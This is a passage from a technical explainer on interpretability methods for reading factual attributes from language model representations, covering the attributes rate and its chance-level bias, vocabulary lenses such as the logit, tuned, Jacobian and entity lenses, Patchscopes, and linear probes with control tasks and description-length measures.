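For GPT-2, the chance rate is about 1,154 / 50,000, or 2.3 percent, which means an average of 1.15 matches among 50 tokens. Random picks would produce at least one match about two times in three, but five or more less than one time in 100. Random matches cannot explain a rate near 50 percent, but they do matter for the 4.1 percent from GPT-2's averaged embeddings, which is less than two percentage points above the chance rate. The 11.5 percent from GPT-J is more than five times its chance rate of 2.1 percent.

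Doubling the bank doubles the chance level. If one subject has a bank of 600 tokens and another has 2,400, their chance levels are 1.2 and 4.8 percent, so the second subject would score higher even if both lists of words were random. Famous subjects tend to have more Wikipedia text and so larger banks. If a model appears to have richer representations of famous people, the reason could partly be that their Wikipedia articles are longer.

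The true bias is probably larger than calculated here, because the top-ranked words are not random. A longer article on a hockey player contains more rival teams, cities and playing terms, which are the words that rank highly for a hockey-related vector. Common words add matches too. NLTK's stopword list doesn't include "also", "first" and "one", so they end up in most banks and can match for almost any subject.

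### Banks of equal size

Sharma and colleagues gave every subject a bank of the same size by keeping the 1,200 most frequent tokens left after filtering, a number they chose to match the average in the original work. Their subjects were technical terms such as "reinforcement learning", and they drew the words from sentences in scientific papers instead of Wikipedia. With banks of equal size, every subject has the same chance level within one model. Researchers would have to leave out subjects with too little text for a full bank, or make all the banks smaller.

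The chance level still differs between models because their vocabularies differ in size. A bank of 1,200 tokens covers 2.4 percent of GPT-2's vocabulary, 3.8 percent of Llama 2's (32,000 tokens), and 0.9 percent of Llama 3.1's (roughly 128,000 tokens).

Selecting by frequency also favors general words over specific ones. Sharma and colleagues ran into this problem elsewhere in their work, when listing technical words for models to predict. For "machine learning", raw frequency produced words such as "Support", "Vector", "Random" and "Forest". When they gave more weight to words that were rare in texts about other terms, the list included "Logistic", "XGBoost" and "AdaBoost". They did not use this weighting for the attributes rate, but it would suit a bank of attributes because it ranks words that fit many subjects, such as "career", lower.

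Even with equal banks, the attributes rate does not measure how much a model knows. Sharma and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B additional training on texts from different fields, some close to artificial intelligence and others as distant as materials science. They checked which measures tracked its ability to complete sentences about artificial intelligence. Their prediction-based scores had correlations of 0.97 and 0.89 with a reference benchmark, while the attributes rate at the last layer showed no correlation. The rate also failed to track this ability for GPT-2 XL and for a version of Llama 2 trained on 12 fields in sequence.

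Measuring at the last layer may explain this failure. After the last layer, the vector at the end of "reinforcement learning" is the model's prediction of the next word, and many good predictions, such as "is" or "has", involve no technical knowledge. The failure is therefore weak evidence about rates in the middle layers, but it is a good reason not to rank models by their last-layer rates.

### Subtracting another subject's bank

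A stronger control is to score the same top-ranked words against the bank of another subject, u, and subtract:

excess = AR(T, A(s)) − AR(T, A(u))

The words in T still come from subject s, so only the bank changes. If the two banks are the same size, the subtraction removes the chance level and most of the matches from words such as "also" and "first".

The excess measures different things depending on the other subject. Suppose 24 of Messier's top 50 words are in his own bank, 21 are in Brett Hull's, and 4 are in the bank of the pianist Ferruccio Busoni. The excess is 40 percentage points against Busoni but only 6 against Hull. The Busoni comparison shows that the vector encodes something about hockey, while the Hull comparison shows how much of the content is specific to Messier. Averaging over several comparison subjects of each kind would make both numbers more stable.

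Kukreja and colleagues applied this kind of control to five models, but they measured only the update that the MLP adds at the last-subject position, m(ℓ), rather than the subject representation itself. At each layer, they compared how strongly this update promotes words from the subject's bank and from another subject's bank. The results are differences in token scores, so they cannot be compared with the percentages above. They used one bank of the subject's attributes from the LRE dataset and another of words from Wikipedia. They removed the words of the prompt, the correct answer, other valid answers and general category words from both banks, so repeating the subject's name could not raise the score.

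The table gives the highest value before the final layer, with its 95 percent interval. Layers count from 0.

| Model | LRE bank: layer | Own minus other | Wikipedia bank: layer | Own minus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 0.151 (0.039 to 0.267) | 30 | 0.231 (0.178 to 0.285) |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 0.229 (0.135 to 0.318) | 29 | 0.186 (0.113 to 0.283) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 0.395 (0.289 to 0.499) | 26 | 0.329 (0.269 to 0.394) |
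| Pythia 6.9B | 21 | 0.160 (0.098 to 0.226) | 30 | 0.198 (0.145 to 0.255) |
| GPT-2 XL | 45 | 0.073 (0.021 to 0.129) | 0 | 0.040 (0.028 to 0.052) |

All ten intervals lie above zero, so in every model at least one MLP update favors the subject's own words. The effect of a single layer is modest. Adding 0.395 to a token's score multiplies its probability relative to an unchanged token by about 1.5, and adding 0.040 multiplies it by 1.04. Kukreja and colleagues calculated the intervals after choosing the best layer, so they do not account for the luck of picking the highest of 27 to 47 values.

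Leaving out the final layer also lowers some of the peaks in the table. In Llama 3.1 8B, the final layer's value for the LRE bank was 1.217, eight times the peak in the table. The final layer's value also exceeded the peak for both banks in Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but was slightly negative for both in GPT-2 XL.

In the four newer models, the peaks come in the last third of the network. This is compatible with the importance of early MLPs in the removal experiment, because removing an early update also changes everything that later layers compute from it, whereas projecting an update measures only what that update adds in a form the output matrix can convert to tokens. The late updates may contribute little to the answer, which rarely changed when Agarwal replaced the subject's vector in late layers.

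Enrichment is not limited to the subject of a factual question. Irrelevant words placed before the question, such as "Computers", also received updates that favored their own associated words, with peaks of 0.110 to 0.386 for words from the same category. But Kukreja and colleagues detected no comparable enrichment at first names in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store", where the names refer to nobody in particular and there are no facts to recall. Putting an irrelevant sentence before a factual question left the subject's own excess almost unchanged.

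### Applying the rate to relation tokens

The rate can also be computed with a bank of attributes for a relation instead of a subject. Liu, Liu and colleagues did this in *Relation Also Knows* (2025) to study why editing one fact about a person often changes other facts about that person. They collected 200 attributes for each relation from Wikidata and measured the rate at the last token of the relation, such as "of" in "Marco Reus is a citizen of". Across 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 XL, the rate among the top 50 tokens rose until layer 36 and then leveled off. Blocking MLP updates lowered the rate much more than blocking attention did.

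Liu and colleagues concluded that the model gathers attributes of the relation at this position and then extracts the answer from them. Their evidence is that the rate and the rank of the correct answer improved together across layers, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in GPT-2 XL and 0.73 in GPT-J. This is weak evidence for extraction, because any two quantities that improve steadily with depth will be highly correlated. The bank also contained the correct answer for 68 percent of the facts in GPT-2 XL and 83 percent in GPT-J, so for those facts, an answer that moved into the top 50 raised the rate by itself.

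The result is harder to interpret at this position because the last relation token is also the end of the prompt, where the model is about to predict a country. We would expect the number of country names among the top 50 to grow as any model narrows down its answer, whether or not it stores a separate set of attributes for "citizen of". The model can also use information from "Marco Reus" at this position, so some of the words may come from the subject. Subtracting the bank of a relation with the same type of answer, such as "was born in the country of", would show how much of the rate is specific to citizenship.

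## Reading attributes with other vocabulary lenses

The attributes rate relies on multiplying an intermediate vector by the output matrix, which the model itself does only after its last layer. Researchers call this direct projection the logit lens, after the logits, the token scores before the softmax. The logit lens fails on some models and in the early layers of most. Other lenses adjust the vector first, and a method called Patchscopes inserts it into a second prompt. Researchers can use any of these methods to check a single attribute, such as how high "hockey" ranks in the vector for Mark Messier.

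### Why the output matrix misses early attributes

The logit lens has no trained parts:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the vector at one position after some layer, norm is the model's final normalization step, and W_U is the output matrix. The model's final vector is h plus the updates from all later layers. The logit lens sets those updates to zero, so it works only if later layers don't change how existing content is represented.

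Suppose vectors had two numbers, and the output matrix scored "hockey" by the second one. An early layer might store hockey as (3, 0). If later layers respond by adding (−3, 3), the final vector is (0, 3) and "hockey" scores 3. Applying the output matrix at the early layer gives "hockey" a score of 0, even though the vector already carries the attribute in its first number.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found this kind of drift in real models. In Pythia 12B, the statistics of two layers' vectors differed more the further apart the layers were. The damage to the logit lens varies by model. It works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

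The logit lens also favors some words regardless of the input. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the average probabilities it assigned to words differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average probabilities from the smallest and largest Pythia models that Belrose and colleagues compared differed by only 0.0068 bits. If "Canada" rises in the ranking from one layer to the next, the cause may therefore be the lens's bias rather than a change in the subject's representation.

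### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for the drift by fitting a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

A and b were trained on ordinary text to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final next-token distribution to the lens's output. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Training needs no attribute labels. The lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the model's output better.

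That target is poorly suited to reading attributes. After "Mark Messier", the next word is likely to be "was" or "is", and a lens can meet its training target by predicting that word without recovering anything about hockey. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tested how well lenses recover concepts that a model works out but does not say, using six sets of prompts and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens overall, and it recovered almost nothing in the two sets where the next token was a period or a newline. The end of a subject's name is similar, because the likely next word there also reveals little about the subject's attributes.

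In the early layers, the fitted matrix A was close to the identity matrix, so it barely changed the vector. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output came from b, which is the same for every subject.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed an alternative that has no prediction target. They measured how small changes to a vector affect the model's final vectors. A Jacobian is a matrix of such effects: each entry gives the change in one number of the output per unit of change in one number of the input. Averaging these matrices gives one matrix J for each layer:

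J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Computing J takes many backward passes through the model, but each reading afterwards needs only one extra matrix multiplication. On Sonnet 4.5, averaging over only 10 prompts was enough to beat the other two lenses.

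This lens is well suited to subjects because J also includes effects on tokens after the next one, which the logit and tuned lenses leave out. In "Mark Messier plays the sport of", for example, the model uses the attribute a few tokens after the name.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, applied the Jacobian lens to the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model from Google, on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At "Dallas", the lens ranked "Texas" highly from layer 6, but the top word remained "Dallas" until "Texas" replaced it at layer 28. Someone who looked only at the top word would detect the attribute 22 layers too late. It is better to choose the attribute words beforehand and record their ranks.

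The Jacobian lens's gain over the logit lens depends on the task. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two on the base version of Gemma 3 4B, without chat training, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the end of the prompt, the Jacobian lens produced "spiders" at layer 21, while the logit lens produced "spider" only after layer 26. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian lens performed best on all six sets of prompts. But its lead over the logit lens was modest on associations and on questions that require two facts in sequence, the two sets most like attribute reading.

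An average of local effects can serve as a general reader because it approximates a linear regression. Let f(h) be the average final vector at the current and later positions. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if the vectors h followed a Gaussian distribution, then

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h. Real vectors are not Gaussian, and the layers in between are not linear. In Qwen3 8B, the errors from both sources were largest in the early layers, where the most computation remains.

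Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. They kept only the strongest 20 percent of pairs and counted the points in the layer-by-position grid where the expected concept was among the top ten words. The average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1. For questions that require several facts, it fell slightly from 16.6 to 16.4, so this refinement may not help with subject attributes.

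Averaging favors content that has the same effect everywhere. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the lens favors directions along which a small change grows through the layers and has consistent effects across positions and contexts. Names fit this description better than ambiguous words do. In Gemma, the lens ranked a country's name first or second at its own token from layer 1. The common words that Zahedi and colleagues used in antonym and translation tasks ranked only about 200th at layer 4, and words with more dictionary senses ranked lower. Copying in another word's vector changed the answer in 80 to 88 percent of cases, so the vectors did carry those words. By the same reasoning, "forward" as a playing position may be harder to read than "hockey".

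### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use the model itself to put a vector into words. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a text that contains the subject, and save the vector at the last-subject position after a source layer.
2. Write a target prompt with a placeholder, such as "The largest city in x".
3. Run the target prompt, and at a chosen target layer replace the vector at "x" with the saved one.
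4. Let the model continue from there, and read what it writes.

Patchscopes can produce a phrase or a sentence, which makes it useful for checking whom a vector represents. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on LLaMA, a few examples of names followed by descriptions and then inserted the vector for "Diana, Princess of Wales". With vectors from layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With layer 5 it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with layer 6 it described Diana herself. The same test could show when the vector for an actor's name represents someone else with the same surname.

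The Patchscopes paper tested how well attributes can be read from GPT-J, using 1,453 data points across 12 relations from the LRE dataset. It took the subject vectors from Wikipedia sentences that mention the subject, and compared Patchscopes with a logistic regression probe trained on the same kind of vector. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the seven factual relations, averaged over source layers.

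| Attribute | Probe | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of company | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Currency of country | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| Company that makes product | 58.9 | 63.2 |
| Constellation of star | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 |

Patchscopes did significantly better than the probe on the first three of these and on three of the five commonsense relations. The probe did significantly better on only one of the 12, the category an object belongs to.

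The scoring rule favored Patchscopes. Its answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one of GPT-J's 28 target layers, while the probe got only one guess. The probe also had little training data, with fewer than 40 data points for six of the relations, and could choose only among answers that occurred in training. This restriction severely limited its ability to predict chief executives, since nearly every company has a different one. For sports and positions, where many athletes share an answer, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

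A correct answer also does not show that the attribute was present at the source layer, because the layers after the insertion can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. If a vector from layer 1 goes into layer 1 of the target prompt, 27 layers of processing remain, and the model can look up the chief executive in the usual way. This may explain why Patchscopes had its clearest advantage over the probe in early layers. Choosing a late target layer leaves fewer layers for this lookup. Anyone using the method to locate attributes should report each combination of source and target layer separately instead of counting the best one.

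The target prompt can also suggest an answer by itself. In one example by Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, the source text describes purple broccoli and the target prompt asks whether the color of "x" is green or purple. The model answered "green". Across four models, faithfulness to the source text was 18.84 percent lower on average for objects with a strongly expected color than for other objects. Their correction runs the question a second time with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of the vector, and uses the scores from that run to offset the model's default:

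corrected scores = (1 + α) × scores with the vector − α × scores with the word

The constant α sets the strength of the correction, which improved results by up to 33 percent in relative terms. However, subtracting what the word alone suggests suits facts stated in the source text. For a subject's stored attributes, it would remove part of what the researcher wants to measure, because the name alone brings them up. A better control for stored attributes is to insert another subject's vector. If the model still answers "Canada", the answer probably comes from the prompt.

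### The entity lens

The Jacobian lens averages over all kinds of words and contexts. Rohweder and colleagues narrowed the average to entities of one type in one neutral prompt, "{} is known for". To read a country, they take several other countries as references and put each into the prompt. For each reference i, they compute the Jacobian J_i, which describes how the final vector at the end of the prompt responds to small changes in the vector at the last-subject position. They apply each Jacobian to the vector s of the country they want to read, and average the results:

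entity lens without subtraction = average of J_i s

The output matrix then turns the result into a ranking of tokens. The lens requires no attribute labels or information about any relation. In OLMo 3 7B, layer 17, about halfway through the network, was used for every relation. Standard automatic differentiation gives the product J_i s in a few passes, so the full matrices are unnecessary.

A second version first subtracts the vector s_i of each reference:

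entity lens with subtraction = average of J_i (s − s_i)

The subtraction was meant to remove what the subject has in common with others of its type. Without it, a reading of Russia may contain "Europe". Subtracting countries such as Spain and Italy should make words like "vodka" and "Kremlin" stand out.

But subtraction can also remove the attribute the researcher is looking for. Rohweder and colleagues tested this on the native languages of 61 French speakers, changing only the reference people. The table gives the median rank of the token "French", where lower is better.

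| Reference people | With subtraction | Without subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 non-French | 47 | 64 |
| 8 from other relations | 102 | 70 |
| 4 French, 4 non-French | 115 | 82 |
| 8 French | 665 | 55 |

With subtraction, replacing the non-French references with French ones worsened the rank of "French" from 47 to 665. For 52 of the 61 people, the rank got steadily worse as the number of French references rose from zero to four to eight. Without subtraction, the same eight French references gave the best result in the column, so the references themselves did not cause the worse rank.

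The difference follows from the formula. The version with subtraction equals the average of J_i s minus the average of J_i s_i. When the subject and the references are all French, both averages contain a component that raises the score of "French", and much of it cancels. This would be hard to spot from the subtracted term, because "French" was not among its top words, which were "Cin", "La", "Une" and "fils".

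For 23 people with other native languages, the effect reversed. The model's answer had a median rank of about 6 with French references and about 93 with non-French references. Rohweder and colleagues prefer the version without subtraction because no reference set is neutral for every subject and relation. Subtraction still suits narrower questions, such as what distinguishes Messier from a stated group of hockey players.

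### A comparison across seven models

Rohweder and colleagues then asked whether a readout that ignores relations can predict which relations a linear map will reproduce. For each relation, they took the rank of the model's own answer in the subject's readout and computed a score:

score = −(median over subjects of log₁₀ rank)

They correlated these scores with faithfulness, which is how often the fitted map gives the same answer as the model. For the attributes rate, they averaged over each relation's subjects. The table shows rank correlations across up to 28 relations.

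| Model | Entity lens, with subtraction | Entity lens, without | Logit lens | Logit lens, with subtraction | Attributes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.44 | −0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.34 | −0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
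| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Both entity lenses have correlations of at least 0.42 in every model, while the logit lens ranges from −0.20 to 0.79. The entity lens is therefore the safer choice for an unfamiliar model, although the logit lens has the highest correlation for GPT-J and Qwen3 8B and nearly matches the entity lens for Mistral. Neither version of the entity lens is clearly better, since the confidence interval for their difference includes zero in all seven models.

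In OLMo, the result does not depend on any one type of subject. When Rohweder and colleagues left out each type in turn, the correlation for the version with subtraction stayed between 0.70 and 0.80. It was 0.78 after they controlled for how common the answer tokens are and how many subjects share an answer.

The lens is much less informative about individual facts. Within a single relation, the answer's rank in the lens had a median correlation of 0.24 with its rank in the fitted map, ranging from −0.40 for universities to 0.66. A high lens score for a relation is therefore weak evidence about any one subject. Confused names and uninformative first tokens such as "University" explain some of the worst cases.

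### Why the attributes rate does so badly

The attributes rate does not predict faithfulness in any of the seven models. One reason is that it gives each subject a single score, whatever the relation. The capital and currency relations, for example, share countries such as France, which has the same rate in both because its vector and attribute bank are the same. Yet in OLMo, faithfulness is 0.88 for capitals and 0.40 for currencies. The entity lens can separate the two relations because it looks up a different answer for each. The answer's median rank is about 7 for capitals and about 31,000 for currencies.

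This limits the correlation but does not force it to zero. If the rate depended only on which of the ten types of subject a relation is about, such as countries or people, the most favorable ordering of the types would still give a correlation of about 0.6, based on OLMo's faithfulness values.

A poor projection cannot fully explain the loss either, which must come largely from the scoring. In Qwen3 8B, the logit lens uses the rank of the answer and has a correlation of 0.79. The attributes rate starts from the same kind of token ranking but uses the share of the top 50 words that match a Wikipedia bank, and its correlation is −0.06.

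With 28 relations, chance would produce a correlation beyond ±0.37 about one time in 20. Only the correlations for OLMo and Gemma 2 fall outside that range, and both are negative. Bank size is one possible cause of these negative correlations, because the comparison used the raw rate without subtracting chance matches. The correlation for Pythia is very weak evidence, because filtering left no words to score for 2,663 subject-relation pairs, which all counted as zero.

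Researchers can still use the attributes rate to compare positions or layers for the same subjects. But a high rate for "France" is no evidence that the currency can be read from the vector. To test that, a researcher needs the rank of "euro", or at least a bank that contains only currencies.

### What the lenses leave out

Most of these lenses rank single tokens, so an attribute that takes several tokens appears only in fragments. On a question whose unstated step was photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens showed "phot". Gurnee and colleagues addressed this by building a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's vectors at the end of short passages that lead up to it, then turned the average into a direction that distinguishes those passages from the rest. This lens ranked "photosynthesis" first, but it shares some of the tuned lens's weaknesses. In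 *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) generate whole names from internal vectors. Their method recovers the entity's name and is unrelated to Rohweder and colleagues' method, though both are called the Entity Lens.

Early layers remain hard to read. Gurnee and colleagues found mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network and could not tell whether the vectors there lack such content or the lens misses it. A chosen word can still rank highly that early, as "Texas" did at layer 6 of 34.

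The lenses are also biased towards what a model tends to say. Rohweder and colleagues had OLMo write freely about each subject, then compared how often the true answer came up with how often the entity lens placed it among its top five words. The respective figures were 96 and 71 percent for the country a city is in, 69 and 36 percent for an athlete's sport, and 11 and 1 percent for a person's father. The two measures had a correlation of 0.57 across 14 relations. An attribute such as gender may be easy to recover from a vector and still rank low, because it is not what people are "known for".

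## Training probes for named attributes

Probes depend less than lenses on what a model tends to output, because they are trained on labeled examples. To measure nationality, a researcher labels a thousand or more people, saves one subject representation for each, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. The classifier will use anything in the vector that correlates with nationality, most obviously the name. It can predict "Italian" from a vector for "Giuseppe" even if the model has stored no fact about the person. Most of the effort in probing therefore goes into finding out what information produces a high score.

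### Fitting a linear probe

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed list of labels, and decide how to treat people with two nationalities. Merge or drop labels that have too few people to test.
2. Put every name into the same neutral prompt, and save the vector at the last-subject position after one layer. The model's weights stay frozen, so only the probe learns.
3. Rescale each number in the vectors to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the training people, so that a few unusually large numbers don't dominate the fit.
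4. Fit the probe on the training people and score it on held-out people, using an entity-level split.

The standard linear probe is a logistic regression:

p = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the subject representation and p gives a probability for each label. W has one row of weights per label, and b has one constant per label. Each row defines a direction, and the label's score rises as h moves in that direction. Training looks for the W and b that minimize

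loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

where n is the number of training people and yᵢ is the correct label for person i. The last term is L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Regularization matters because the vectors often have more dimensions than there are people. In Pythia 2.8B, each vector has 2,560 numbers. A linear probe with that many inputs can perfectly fit almost any labels for 1,200 people, even random ones. Its accuracy on the training people is therefore no evidence that the vectors carry the attribute.

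Plain accuracy on held-out people can also mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Balanced accuracy gives each of the K labels equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (1/K) Σ (people correctly given label k / people with label k)

A probe that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 1/K, where K is the number of possible labels. Weighting each example's training loss by the inverse frequency of its label trains the probe for balanced accuracy.

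For a numeric attribute such as birth year, a linear regression replaces the softmax. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographic facts, scores such probes by error reduction, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to its error when trained on shuffled labels. A birth-year probe with an average error of 12 years, compared with 30 when trained on shuffled labels, would score 0.6.

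### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has data on 2,000 people of four different nationalities and holds out 400 people for testing. Of those 400, 50 percent are American, 20 percent French, 20 percent Italian, and 10 percent Japanese. The figures in the table are invented for illustration. The middle columns give the number of people the probe classifies correctly.

| Input to the probe | American (200) | French (80) | Italian (80) | Japanese (40) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
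|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, always "American" | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of the name's token embeddings | 170 | 48 | 56 | 34 | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| Middle layer, untrained model | 160 | 40 | 48 | 30 | 69.5% | 66.3% |
| Middle layer, trained model | 190 | 68 | 72 | 36 | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| Middle layer, shuffled labels | 160 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 43.8% | 25.3% |

The middle-layer probe is far better than a constant guess, but a probe on the name embeddings already reaches 75 percent balanced accuracy. The layers add at most 15 points, and some of that gain may come from better guesses based on the name. Unlike an average of embeddings, the layers can combine "Daniel" and "Ceccaldi" into a more precise estimate of where such a name is common.

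Shuffling the labels before training brings balanced accuracy down to chance. This rules out some errors, such as people from the test set leaking into the training set. But it does not show whether the probe relies on stored facts or on cues in the name, because shuffling also breaks the link between "Giuseppe" and "Italian".

The test set also has only 40 people with the rarest label, Japanese. Classifying one more or one fewer of them correctly changes balanced accuracy by 0.6 points, and the standard error on the 36 out of 40 is about 5 percentage points. A difference of one or two points between neighboring layers would therefore mean little.

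### Guessing from the name

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) showed how much a model's answers can depend on names alone. The paper asked BERT for the native language of five French-speaking actors. BERT correctly answered French only for Jean Marais, whose name is typically French. It answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

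They then filtered out questions whose answers BERT could guess from a person's name. For each person, they had BERT complete a sentence such as "Ceccaldi is a common name in the following language", once with the last name and once with the first. If the correct answer to the factual question was among BERT's top three completions for either name, they deleted the question. This removed 58 percent of the questions about native language and 56 percent of those about nationality. A simpler filter deleted questions whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch, and removed 81 percent of the questions about manufacturers.

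With both filters, the smaller BERT model's score fell from 29.2 to 20.2 percent. A version of BERT that received a vector for the entity in place of its name fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 percent. Most of BERT's loss therefore came from losing helpful names rather than from the remaining questions being harder.

A probe has access to the same cues, so it needs a name-only classifier for comparison, one that sees the name's letters or tokens but no vectors from the model's layers. This classifier should be as strong as possible, because a weak one would make the model appear to have learned more about the subjects than it has. It requires no runs of the model, so the researcher can train it on many thousands of extra names.

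Another useful comparison covers only people with misleading names, which in the example are the 92 of 400 whose nationality the name embeddings get wrong. If the middle-layer probe classifies 62 of them correctly, it is probably picking up more than the name. However, any second classifier will get some of these people right just because it makes different mistakes, and the probe on the untrained model shows how many to expect.

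Deleting everyone whose name hints at the attribute, as Poerner and colleagues did, leaves an unusual group of people, so a probe's score on them is a poor estimate for people in general. The filter would remove Giuseppe Verdi, for example, even though the model may well have stored that he was Italian.

For some attributes, the text before the vector confounds the probe more than the name does. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had a Gemma 3 model write 270 academic introductions as a British or Chinese author. A linear probe on the vectors of the generated text predicted the nationality with 96.8 percent accuracy at the best layer. But the prompts had specified the nationality, so the probe detected a trace of the instructions rather than a fact the model had recalled. Jackson and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words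 of the generated texts, which plays the same role as the name-only classifier for subjects.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe might score well by memorizing which input goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity with a control task. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

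selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are about equally accurate on real labels but differ greatly in their ability to memorize. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reduce memorization. Shrinking the hidden layer did, as did training on fewer examples, because the real pattern took less data to learn than the random one.

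This control needs changing for subject representations. In the original task, the same words appear in the training and test sets, so a probe can score well on the control by memorizing labels. With an entity-level split, no test person appears in training, so no probe can predict the test people's random labels better than chance. Selectivity then becomes accuracy minus chance for every probe.

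The random labels therefore have to depend on something that people in the training and test sets share. Giving every "Michael" the label "French" and every "Giuseppe" the label "Japanese" would measure how easily the probe can read first names. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted control tasks in this way for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a vector from a chain of reasoning will help when inserted into another run. Vectors from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all vectors at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success.

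The second control suits names well. A researcher could shuffle nationalities only among people with the same first name. The control probe could still learn that most people called Giuseppe are Italian, so the difference between the real probe and the control would show what the vector adds beyond the first name. This control requires several people per first name, and it does not control for surnames.

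*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That conclusion is too strong for nationality. In the example, the middle-layer probe beats its shuffled-label control by 64.7 points, but a probe on the name embeddings would beat the same control by 49.7 points.

Low selectivity is ambiguous too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. Each random label depends only on the word's identity, which the vector does encode, so control accuracy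 partly measures how easily a probe can recover that identity.

This also affects comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2 against 96.6 percent. But its selectivity was lower on the first layer, at 26.0 against 31.4, perhaps because word identity is easier to read there. Early layers may have the same advantage when the probe reads a subject's attributes, since their representations are still similar to the embeddings of the name's tokens.

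### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe does after training, but not how much data it needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines both in one number, the fewest bits one person needs to send another all the labels when both have the vectors. The easier it is to learn the labels from the vectors, the shorter the message.

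In the online version, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels at log₂ K bits each. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, where each label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigned to it. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | vectors, probe trained on earlier blocks)

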